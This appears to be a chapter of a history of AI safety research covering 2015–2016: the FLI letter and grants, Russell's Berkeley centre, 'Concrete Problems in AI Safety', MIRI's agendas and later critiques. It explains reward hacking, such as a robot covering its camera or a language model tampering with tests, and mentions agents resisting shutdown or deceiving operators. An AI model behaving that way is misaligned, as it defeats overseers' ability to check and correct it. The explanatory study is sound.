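AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in order. Much of the leadership of AI research appears before anyone associated with the warnings in the newspapers. Russell is first, Dietterich is second, and LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Norvig and Etzioni are all among the first sixteen. Musk is 37th, Bostrom 45th and Yudkowsky 48th.

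### Agreement or goodwill

By the end of 2015 the letter had more than 8,600 signatures. The total is poor evidence of opinion among machine-learning researchers, because anyone could sign, and the magazine's editor noted that the signers included artists, film-makers and health-care professionals. The individual names are more informative. LeCun and Etzioni both signed. Thirteen months after signing, LeCun dismissed on Facebook the idea of a robot takeover, and in September 2016 Etzioni used his poll of AAAI Fellows to play down the threat. Their statements were consistent with signing, because the letter did not require signers to believe in the threat. Ng and Brooks do not appear among the institute's prominent signatories, although the full list is far longer.

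The signatures therefore show goodwill towards a broad research programme and some concern for the field's reputation. Rossi told *New Scientist* it was important for everybody to know that AI researchers were thinking seriously about these concerns.

Goodwill was still useful, because a student whose supervisor called safety research cranky could now reply that the president of AAAI and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory had publicly called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. The one documented effect on a mainstream funder appears in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a review by Open Philanthropy, which had helped to pay for the institute's grants. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls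 for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over such calls than it had thought.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

Four days after the letter's announcement, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk's explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The researchers had not used the term "AI safety", so Musk was giving their words a stronger meaning than some of them intended.

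The institute invited proposals for about $6 million of the gift. Roughly 300 researchers and teams applied, asking for $105 million altogether, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced 37 winners. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It also wanted to make more room for shorter projects, which were limited by a condition that the institute spend Musk's money in equal amounts over three years.

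The institute's annual report gives the total as $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to about $6.7 million, and a later page from the institute gives $6.5 million. The table shows eight of the awards.

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | Centre for AI strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Value alignment | $342,727 |
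| Francesca Rossi | Padua | Ethical principles in collective decisions | $275,000 |
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Detecting failures in advance | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein | MIRI | Aligning superintelligence | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Detecting and explaining anomalies | $200,000 |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | Human oversight | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace | MIRI | AI Impacts | $49,310 |

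Bostrom's award, by far the largest, went to his institute and to CSER. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes it as funding both policy and technical research. Only two of the 37 project titles include the word "superintelligence", and those two grants came to $350,000. Most of the rest went to university researchers working on subjects such as verification, robustness, law and economics.

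Deep learning was the most active area of AI at the time, but its researchers largely stayed away. Open Philanthropy noticed that the field was under-represented among the winners and suspected that the size of the grants was part of the reason. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, some applicants thought the grants were too small to justify the paperwork, and a few applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds.

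### Where some of the money went

Dietterich's grant shows how a worry about advanced AI could become an ordinary machine-learning project. He told Kumar that early AI had dealt with "known knowns", such as the rules of chess, and later AI with "known unknowns", such as the odds of a card turning up. He wanted to study "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers had never thought of.

Part of the plan built on an existing statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has learned to label everything it meets as either a rug or a chair, and keeps $n$ labelled examples for comparison. For each example $i$, it computes a score $a_i$ for how odd the object looks under its correct label. When the robot meets a new object, it computes a score $a(y)$ for how odd that object would look under each possible label $y$, and then

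$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of examples with } a_i \ge a(y)}{n + 1}.$$

The robot discards every label for which $p(y)$ is 0.05 or less. As long as new objects come from the same source as the old ones, it will discard the correct label at most 5% of the time. Suppose the robot meets a sleeping cat. Two of its 99 examples look at least as odd as the cat would if it were labeled a rug, so $p = 3/100$. One looks at least as odd as the cat would if it were labeled a chair, so $p = 2/100$. The robot discards both labels, which is a sign that it has met something new and should stop.

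This works only if unfamiliar things really do get high scores. With a poorly chosen score, the cat might pass for a normal rug. Dietterich's team therefore proposed basing the scores on anomaly-detection algorithms. His colleague Alan Fern presented their work at a colloquium in Berkeley the following year, and the work did not require the audience to have an opinion about superintelligence.

Some grants funded much smaller projects. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that her award, combined with $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts, which later documented Etzioni's poll, publishes its findings as web articles. In its proposal, the project mentioned a preliminary estimate of the brain's computing power and a collection of cases of abrupt technological progress.

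Russell's grant is harder to trace to specific research. In 2016 he and his colleagues developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to help a person while still working out what the person wants. This fits his grant on value alignment, but he also had about $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, so the subject alone does not show which money paid for the work.

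### New work or new labels

The proposals published on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* show signs of both new research and old research described in the funder's vocabulary. One team wanted to improve program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program to fit them. The team began its proposal by calling "valid behavior" a goal of AI, using a term from the research-priorities document. This may have been a fair description of the work, or only a convenient one. MIRI proposed to "continue" its work on two of its topics, so its grant mostly supported people already committed to the subject. By contrast, Daniel Weld of the University of Washington proposed methods to stop planning and reinforcement-learning systems from causing harmful side effects, and wrote that existing planners could not distinguish good side effects from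 bad ones.

Open Philanthropy's review is the best evidence on the question. Open Philanthropy considered nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the money, and four others especially likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and Open Philanthropy thought they would probably have done something similar anyway. It thought the same of at least some of the six policy and strategy grants. It had also become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" safety while continuing work the researchers had already planned.

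The reviewers did not study the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. They were also not independent, since Dewey, whose impressions the review relies on, had co-written the research-priorities document and helped to run the grant round before joining Open Philanthropy. Those ties gave him reason to be generous, which makes the complaint about relabelling more credible. The budgets also support the complaint. The three-year projects received about $60,000 a year on average, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost, and a professor can't start much new research with that amount without other funding.

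On this evidence, perhaps a quarter to a third of the grants led to work that would not otherwise have existed. The institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme therefore includes some that grantees might have written anyway. Relabelled work may still have helped the subject's reputation, because established professors who accepted safety grants publicly associated themselves with AI safety.

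Dario Amodei received no grant but joined the round's review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for eleven first-round proposals, of which ten advanced and four won funding. Open Philanthropy thought the experience might have increased his engagement with AI safety, though it was not confident. A year later he led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Stuart Russell and the Berkeley centre

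Russell was on the organising committee in Puerto Rico, signed the letter first, co-wrote the attached document and received the largest grant for a single project. His standing came partly from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard introductory textbook on AI, which he wrote with Norvig. Many people who reviewed papers and sat on hiring committees had learned the subject from it. Ng and Brooks could complain that Musk and Hawking did not build AI, but they could not reasonably say the same of Russell. The textbook presents AI as the design of agents that pursue objectives well, so when Russell warned that an agent might pursue a badly chosen objective too well, he was pointing out a weakness in the approach he had taught.

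In August 2016 Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. This was nearly as much as the 37 grant winners of 2015 received combined. Open Philanthropy had the impression that philanthropists who succeeded in building new fields very often paid for new academic centres, and it hoped that one at a major university would secure a place for safety within machine learning. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy also wrote, as praise, that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the dangers of advanced AI, which also shows how much still depended on him.

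The centre seems to have drawn in new people. Five of the seven collaborators named in the grant had not led projects in the 2015 round, including the Berkeley computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. The other two, Selman and Michael Wellman of Michigan, had. Open Philanthropy estimated only a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures later gave it more than $12 million on top of the original grant.

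### The 2016 colloquium and the company teams

The older safety organisations now had academics to talk to. The Future of Humanity Institute began sending researchers to NIPS and ICML as part of what it called a "strategy for deeper integration with the wider ML community". The institute and MIRI also held a series of talks and workshops at MIRI's office in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes the series as focused on technical questions that already looked tractable.

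MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* reports 17 talks, four weekend workshops and more than 50 visitors from 25 institutions, with about 15 people present on a typical day. Russell opened the series by arguing that AI needed a "fundamental reorientation" towards systems that are provably beneficial. MIRI (2016) also lists Dietterich, Rossi, Selman, Christiano and Stefano Ermon of Stanford as speakers, all of whom had won grants the year before. Because the grants and the colloquium reached many of the same people, they are not separate evidence of growing interest.

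The workshop on specifying preferences drew the most excitement. Some participants also built test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated tasks that researchers use to compare reinforcement-learning agents. One environment tested whether an operator could interrupt the agent. David Krueger, who had met with much disbelief in Montreal three years earlier, was one of the builders.

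By then companies had started to hire safety researchers. Musk and the investor Sam Altman had backed the founding of OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, in December 2015. Timelines Wiki dates the growth of OpenAI's safety work to 2016, when Amodei moved there from Google. Christiano joined soon afterwards. DeepMind, whose founders had helped plan the Puerto Rico meeting, built up its own safety team, whose members included Krakovna and Jan Leike, one of the colloquium's participants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and MIRI $3.75 million, which suggests that it expected more of the important work to happen at OpenAI.

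A company job helped a young researcher more than a small grant did, because it provided a salary, powerful computers and colleagues who trained neural networks every day. It was also stronger evidence of credibility than a signature, since it cost the employer money, although such a team could also improve the employer's reputation. Amodei and Christiano both left OpenAI around the end of 2020, Amodei to co-found the AI company Anthropic and Christiano to start the Alignment Research Center.

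### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held a second meeting from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. CSER's three co-founders all took part, and CSER (2017) called it a sequel to the "landmark" meeting in Puerto Rico. More than 100 people attended and produced 23 principles for AI research. 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed them.

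The Asilomar principles went further than the 2015 letter because one of them explicitly mentions existential risk. It calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of such risks. Expected impact is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so the effort required depends on a probability that each reader has to estimate. Someone who considered catastrophe almost impossible could accept the principle and still see little need for action, and the signatories included both LeCun and Yudkowsky.

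## Restating the worries as machine-learning problems

By 2016 researchers could find funding and even jobs in AI safety, but they still had no list of problems detailed enough to start experiments on. Stuart Russell and his co-authors had discussed accidents only briefly in their 2015 paper on research priorities. Dario Amodei thought somebody should write such a list because of his work on speech recognition at Baidu and Google.

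Amodei explained on Conn's podcast that a speech recogniser could do almost as well as a person on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers, but terribly on accented or noisy ones. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas, partly because so many of its training photographs showed white people. He found a fair amount of research on failures like these, but papers on one kind of failure rarely referred to papers on another, many dealt with a single application, and much of the work was older than the recent advances in deep learning. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, meanwhile, were writing about machines smarter than people. Amodei saw a "middle space" between these two kinds of work, where researchers could look for general lessons in the systems they were building or would build in the next few years.

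Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to fill this gap. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, supported by his grant from the Future of Life Institute. They thanked Peter Norvig, Google's Jeff Dean, Jessica Taylor of MIRI and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for their help. The paper came out in June 2016 as a preprint with Google's name on it, and no conference had accepted it.

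"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It supports work on privacy, fairness and economic effects but leaves those subjects to others. It also sets superintelligence aside, on the grounds that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which tend to make the discussion speculative.

### Where an accident starts

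Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, in which case even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm. A designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system must extrapolate from a few examples. Or the objective may be fine, but the system does harm because it is still learning or because conditions differ from those it was trained in.

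These three sources gave them five research problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Source of failure | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object |
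| Harm during learning | Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Distributional shift | Use a factory's harsh chemicals on an office floor |

They expected all five to matter more as reinforcement learning spread, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as machines began to act directly instead of advising people.

### Side effects

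Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room. It earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each second it spends moving. If it takes the straight route, it arrives in 4 seconds but breaks a vase. If it takes a detour, it arrives in 6 seconds and breaks nothing. The straight route scores 6, the detour scores 4 and standing still scores 0, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

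The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. Amodei and colleagues suggested an "impact regularizer", a general penalty for changing the surroundings. In one version, the robot maximises

$$R - \lambda \, d(s, s_{\text{null}}),$$

where $R$ is the score for the task, $s$ is the state of the room afterwards, $s_{\text{null}}$ is the state it would have reached if the robot had done nothing, $d$ measures the difference between the two, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that difference. For this example, let $d$ count the objects that end up moved or broken. The box counts too, so $d$ is 1 for the detour and 2 for the straight route.

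| $\lambda$ | Straight route | Detour | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Straight route |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | Straight route |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Detour |
| 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 | Standing still |

The penalty works only when $\lambda$ is between 2 and 4. Below 2 the robot still breaks the vase, and above 4 it leaves the box where it is. In a real office, a designer would not know these limits in advance.

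The choice of comparison also matters. A simpler penalty would compare the room with its starting state, $s_0$. But if a colleague then moved a chair, the robot would lose points and have a reason to stop the colleague or put the chair back. Comparing with $s_{\text{null}}$ avoids this, because the colleague would have moved the chair anyway. But it requires defining "doing nothing", which is hard for a robot that is already holding a heavy box. The measure $d$ also depends on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan may count as constantly changing, or as not changing at all if it is described as "a fan that is on".

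Another idea was to keep the robot out of positions where it could easily do damage, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, roughly the amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can transmit to the future state of its surroundings:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the later state, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which measures how much one reveals about the other. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and giving it the key increases its empowerment. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment but explained why this would not work as it stood. A button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two choices, so it counts as one bit of information. A robot penalised for being able to break a vase might break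 it at once to lose that ability.

They proposed a much simpler experiment, in which an agent moves a block through a simulated room full of vases that are in new places each time. The experimenter leaves the vases out of the reward and checks whether an agent with a general penalty learns to go round them. If it does, the next step might be a real environment, and the eventual aim is a penalty that also works for entirely new tasks.

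### Reward hacking

The robot's designer wants a clean office, but the robot is rewarded for what its camera records. If $s$ is the true state of the office and $o$ is the camera's picture of it, the designer cares about $V(s)$ while the robot maximises $R(o)$. If the robot covers the lens, the office stays as dirty as before, but the robot gets a perfect score. In theory, a designer can always find a reward based on the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but that reward often depends on a history too long and complicated for anyone to use.

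Amodei and colleagues listed several other causes. One is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. An office that uses a lot of bleach is usually clean, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Another is that some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom could tamper with that device. The problem is worst when a person gives the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce that person.

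"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also answered an objection close to Yann LeCun's, that bad objectives are just mistakes by individual engineers. It argued that if reward hacking has general causes, it is a proper subject for research, and telling each engineer to be more careful will not be enough. Its examples included game-playing programs that win by exploiting glitches, and a circuit produced by simulated evolution that was meant to keep time but became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. These cases are better evidence that capable people get objectives wrong than that such mistakes are dangerous. The paper conceded that engineers could usually fix such faults in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm.

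None of the proposed defences was complete. Capping the reward does not help if the agent can earn the full amount by covering its camera. Several different rewards are harder to cheat than one, unless the same trick works on all of them. A designer can also deliberately leave a loophole as a "trip wire" and shut down any agent that exploits it, although a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

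"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed experiments with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent alter its own observations. In a detailed physics simulation, for example, an agent might learn to bend the light reaching its camera. The experimenter would look for a training method that keeps the agent working on the outside world even when it could deceive itself.

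### Scalable oversight

An owner who spent a few hours inspecting the office might judge the robot's work best, but nobody can do that after every attempt. The robot must learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether the owner looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. Amodei told Conn's listeners that the robot illustrated how subtle human preferences can be. For example, a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert but rubbish the day after.

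Amodei and colleagues framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent works through $N$ episodes and tries to maximise the average reward over all of them,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

but it sees $r_i$ for only a small share of the episodes. It could ignore the rest, which would make learning very slow. A better agent would discover cheap signals that predict the owner's verdict, and also when those signals stop being reliable. Sweeping dirt under a rug makes an office look clean, but the owner's next full inspection would reveal that a clean-looking floor no longer meant a clean floor.

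The suggested first test was a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The experimenter reveals the reward in a random 10% of episodes and checks whether the agent learns nearly as fast as one that sees every reward. The next test would use Atari games, with an agent that chooses when to ask for its score. Such an agent would be useful even to people with no interest in safety, because human feedback is expensive.

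### Safe exploration and unfamiliar conditions

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it cannot predict. A common method is to act at random some of the time. If 1% of the cleaning robot's actions are random, and one random action in a thousand puts the wet mop in a socket, this will happen about ten times in a million actions. An agent may lose a few points for such a mistake in a video game, but the same kind of mistake can destroy a real robot.

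Researchers had already written a good deal about this problem. One approach replaces the usual goal of the highest expected reward with a goal that limits disasters, for example

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{catastrophe}) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest risk the designer will accept. Others let the agent practise in simulation, learn from an expert's demonstrations, or experiment only where it can recover, as a small drone can when it is high above the ground. According to Amodei and colleagues, nobody had yet tried the risk-limiting methods with deep neural networks. They proposed a set of simulated worlds containing many different traps, with enough of a pattern that a good agent could foresee a trap it had never met.

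Distributional shift is the statistical name for a change between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Write $p_0$ for the training data and $p^*$ for the new data. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that often does well on $p^*$ and also recognises when it is doing badly. Some existing methods assume that only the inputs $x$ change, while the right answer $y$ for any given input stays the same. The designer can then give each training example the weight

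$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

If carpet covers 10% of the floors in the robot's training data and 90% of the floors in its new office, the method gives each carpet example a weight of nine and each hard-floor example a weight of one-ninth. It breaks down if the training data contained no carpet. It also fails if the right treatment for a given floor differs between the two buildings. The robot would then keep using the wrong chemical with full confidence, and nobody could test for the difference without labelled examples from the new office.

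The proposed experiment was in speech recognition, Amodei's own field. Researchers would train a leading speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and then test it on noisy and accented speech. The recogniser would have to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the words it rated 70% certain were right, but it would not have to transcribe everything correctly. Recognisers at the time were usually overconfident.

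### From *Superintelligence* to the cleaning robot

The paper draws most clearly on Bostrom in the two problems that come from a wrong objective. In *Superintelligence*, he imagined a powerful AI that has the goal "Make us smile" and achieves it by paralysing people's faces into permanent smiles. He called this perverse instantiation, and Amodei and colleagues described the same failure as reward hacking. Smiles usually indicate happiness, and heavy use of bleach usually indicates a clean office, but both signals become worthless when an agent pursues them hard enough. A doctoral student could test the restated version with only a simulated robot and a separate measure of cleanliness.

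Bostrom also warned of "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the relevant chapter, describes this as an AI diverting most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense, as when a paperclip maker turns the planet into counting equipment. *Concrete Problems* makes a corresponding claim that an agent whose objective covers only one part of its environment is indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain in its task. The paper uses a vase as its example instead of the planet, and its remedy is a penalty that someone can write down and try. Amodei said on the podcast that these problems, in a system more powerful than people, would produce some of Bostrom's scenarios.

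The restatement left out most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting catastrophe, above all instrumental convergence. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) followed him in arguing that instrumental convergence would give a superintelligent agent a reason to deceive its operators. *Concrete Problems* has no section on the subject. It mentions in a parenthesis an agent that prevents its own shutdown, and it mentions the possibility of deception in a remark about trip wires. It gives no date for human-level AI and no probability of disaster, and some critics later accused it of hiding existential risk.

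The omission had a practical reason. No agent in 2016 could plan to deceive its operators, so experimenters had nothing to observe. But a remedy that works on weak agents may work only because they are weak. An agent that cannot think of a way to evade the penalty will go round the vase, but that is little evidence that a more capable agent would do the same.

### MIRI's rival agendas

MIRI started from that limitation. In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein argued that no amount of testing could justify trust in a superintelligent system without a theory of why it should behave well. They compared the situation to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too large to search, but later programmers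 could use the idea to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal reasoning for an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about. Its topics included decision theory and logical uncertainty, which concerns how an agent should estimate the truth of a mathematical claim without time to prove it.

The two programmes also chose their problems by nearly opposite rules. Soares and Fallenstein looked for "uncrowded" subjects that ordinary AI research would probably not solve. They considered the mathematical checking of programs crucial but left it out because many people already worked on it. As MIRI noted in *New paper* (2016), the 2014 agenda began with the least understood long-term problems, while *Concrete Problems* began with the ones most relevant to current systems, because these were easiest to connect to existing research.

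MIRI's rule made sense for an organisation that wanted to do work others would not. It also meant that few people at NIPS or ICML had the background to review the results, while hundreds of them already worked on exploration or changing data. The second rule was clearly better for credibility, but that does not mean it picked the problems that matter most for superintelligence.

By then MIRI had moved some way towards machine learning. MIRI (2016) announced in May, a month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, that half its team would spend most of their time on a new agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described the agenda's eight topics, some of which came out of conversations with Christiano. Several closely match topics on the Google list. Taylor and colleagues said that "inductive ambiguity identification" posed the same underlying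 technical challenge as distributional shift, and they too wanted to measure and limit an agent's impact. Other topics, such as "mild optimization", which means designing an agent that stops once it has done a job well enough, had no counterpart on the Google list.

Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that, after a certain period, a system would make no significant mistakes. They also rejected any solution that relied on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. A robot that avoided 99% of vases would not meet their standard, though it might be considered an excellent result at a machine-learning conference.

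### How people received the paper

Amodei told Conn's listeners in August 2016 that the reaction had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He said newspapers had described serious engineers being practical about risk, and AI researchers liked having problems they could write papers about. People worried about the distant future were also pleased, although he disagreed with them about tactics because he wanted to work on problems he could test now. He cited Oren Etzioni's approval as a sign that even sceptics had changed their minds.

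Etzioni had told MIT Technology Review, "It's the right people asking the right questions." He then added, "As for the right answers—time will tell", which Amodei did not repeat. Etzioni also thought it unclear whether the experiments would be useful in practice. His approval did not mean that he had changed his mind about superintelligence, and three months later he published his poll against Bostrom.

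Amodei had a stake in how the paper was received. He had co-written it, had just joined OpenAI to continue the work, and was speaking on a podcast run by an institute that had paid part of a co-author's salary. People who thought the paper trivial had little reason to tell him so. He said he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems, though he had heard people treat them as someone else's job. He did not mind that attitude in a large part of the field, provided enough others took the work on.

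Other early praise came from similar sources. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, but she had given detailed comments on a draft. Two years later, in a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, Sodhani (2018) still considered it one of the most important pieces on AI safety. OpenAI's enthusiastic announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), is more revealing because it acknowledged that many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research was possible yet. The press had not entirely given up its old habits either. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) introduced the paper alongside a "kill switch for rogue AI systems".

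Research by people with no stake in the paper's success would be the best evidence of interest. Amodei promised experiments from his own group, which began to appear within months.

### Raji and Dobbe's objection

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe asked whether the original paper's categories explain real accidents. They compared three of its five problems with actual cases. Their short workshop paper, written at New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, cites nothing later than 2020.

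For safe exploration, they chose cars that companies were still developing on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida. The driver could have taken over at any time, but the investigators found he had relied too heavily on the automation.

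Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which had exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations and then faced a privacy lawsuit. They argued that a company may know about a harm and accept it, so researchers should not assume that designers mean well. They also counted harm done in building a system, such as poor pay for the people who label its data.

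The example chosen for oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators approved a new drug after results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors then revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice.

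Some of these examples fit badly. Netflix released the records deliberately, so the release was not an accident in the paper's sense, and Watson's trouble with a new drug looks more like distributional shift than a shortage of oversight. Amodei and colleagues had also listed privacy and fairness as urgent related subjects, and warned that a method for avoiding side effects could not replace testing and careful thought about each system. A few cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often accidents have organisational causes.

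The two car crashes are harder to answer because both fit the definition. *Concrete Problems* suggests that an agent could check risky actions with a person, and warns that the questions might come too often or too fast. It does not consider that the person might be looking at a phone. A better learning algorithm could have saved the woman in Tempe, since the car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. But a researcher who worked only on the algorithm would have missed the driver's distraction, which the investigators considered the most important cause.

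### The five problems in 2025 and 2026

Schulman and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the original list, helped revise it five years later. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers hazards in the way people deploy a system. It discussed commercial pressure as a cause of accidents, using the example of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. This brought the agenda closer to Raji and Dobbe's concerns. The paper also reported little success with distributional shift. Models were still often overconfident, and programs meant to detect unfamiliar images could not reliably flag random noise.

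Language models have since changed what researchers study under the old names. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests can sometimes get the reward by tampering with the tests. Research on scalable oversight now mostly concerns how people can judge long answers or programs that they cannot fully check. An AI agent with control of a computer can delete files unrelated to its task, much like the laptop in Etzioni's lecture. Safe exploration gets less attention as a separate subject, though it still matters whenever an agent in training can reach the outside world. As of 2026, nobody has a general solution to any of the five problems.

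The paper has become a standard reference. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites it along with Raji and Dobbe's criticism and the 2021 agenda. Its problems also appear in an AI textbook, in a section called *Social Impact* that replaces the cleaning robot with a delivery robot that throws away all the mail so that none remains undelivered.

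## Symposia and workshops at the machine-learning conferences

A workshop paper was a realistic option for a student who tried one of the experiments from *Concrete Problems* in the summer of 2016 and had a promising but unfinished result by the autumn. The main track of NIPS would probably have rejected the work, and a post on LessWrong would have done little for the student's career.

Researchers can see from a workshop's call for papers which questions at least a few colleagues take seriously, and an author who responds risks weeks of work instead of a year. The conference programme lists well-known speakers beside the new subject. An annual workshop also gives people who work alone in different universities a regular place to meet. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped to sponsor a safety workshop at NIPS in 2016, wrote that such workshops "embed safety in the wider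 field, and provide a publication venue".

### "Algorithms Among Us", 2015

NIPS had held a public debate on the subject a year earlier. The debate grew partly out of a conversation at the 2014 conference banquet, which the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence recalled in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016). Elon Musk had said that AI developers were "summoning the demon", which seemed ridiculous to people whose programs were only beginning to recognise speech and objects. Lawrence and his companions had different priorities, but they agreed that if they stayed out of the debate, others would speak for them.

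The organisers of NIPS 2015 were also worried that a few large topics, such as deep learning, would take over the conference. They revived an old format, the symposium, a longer session on a subject of wide interest. They chose three symposia, including "Algorithms Among Us", proposed by Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored it, as Conn (2015) announced in *NIPS Symposium 2015*, and several of the institute's staff and volunteers helped organise it.

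In the description reproduced in CSER's *NIPS 2015*, the organisers promised to discuss privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They warned that machine learning could become a victim of public debate, as genetic engineering had. They did not mention superintelligence, although two of the three panels were about human-level AI.

The first panel, on near-term issues, included Thomas Dietterich, Lawrence, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the Microsoft computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Jobs were the main worry throughout the symposium. Yann LeCun thought the economy would adapt, as it had after the steam engine, but Brynjolfsson and Andrew Ng replied that technology now changed much faster.

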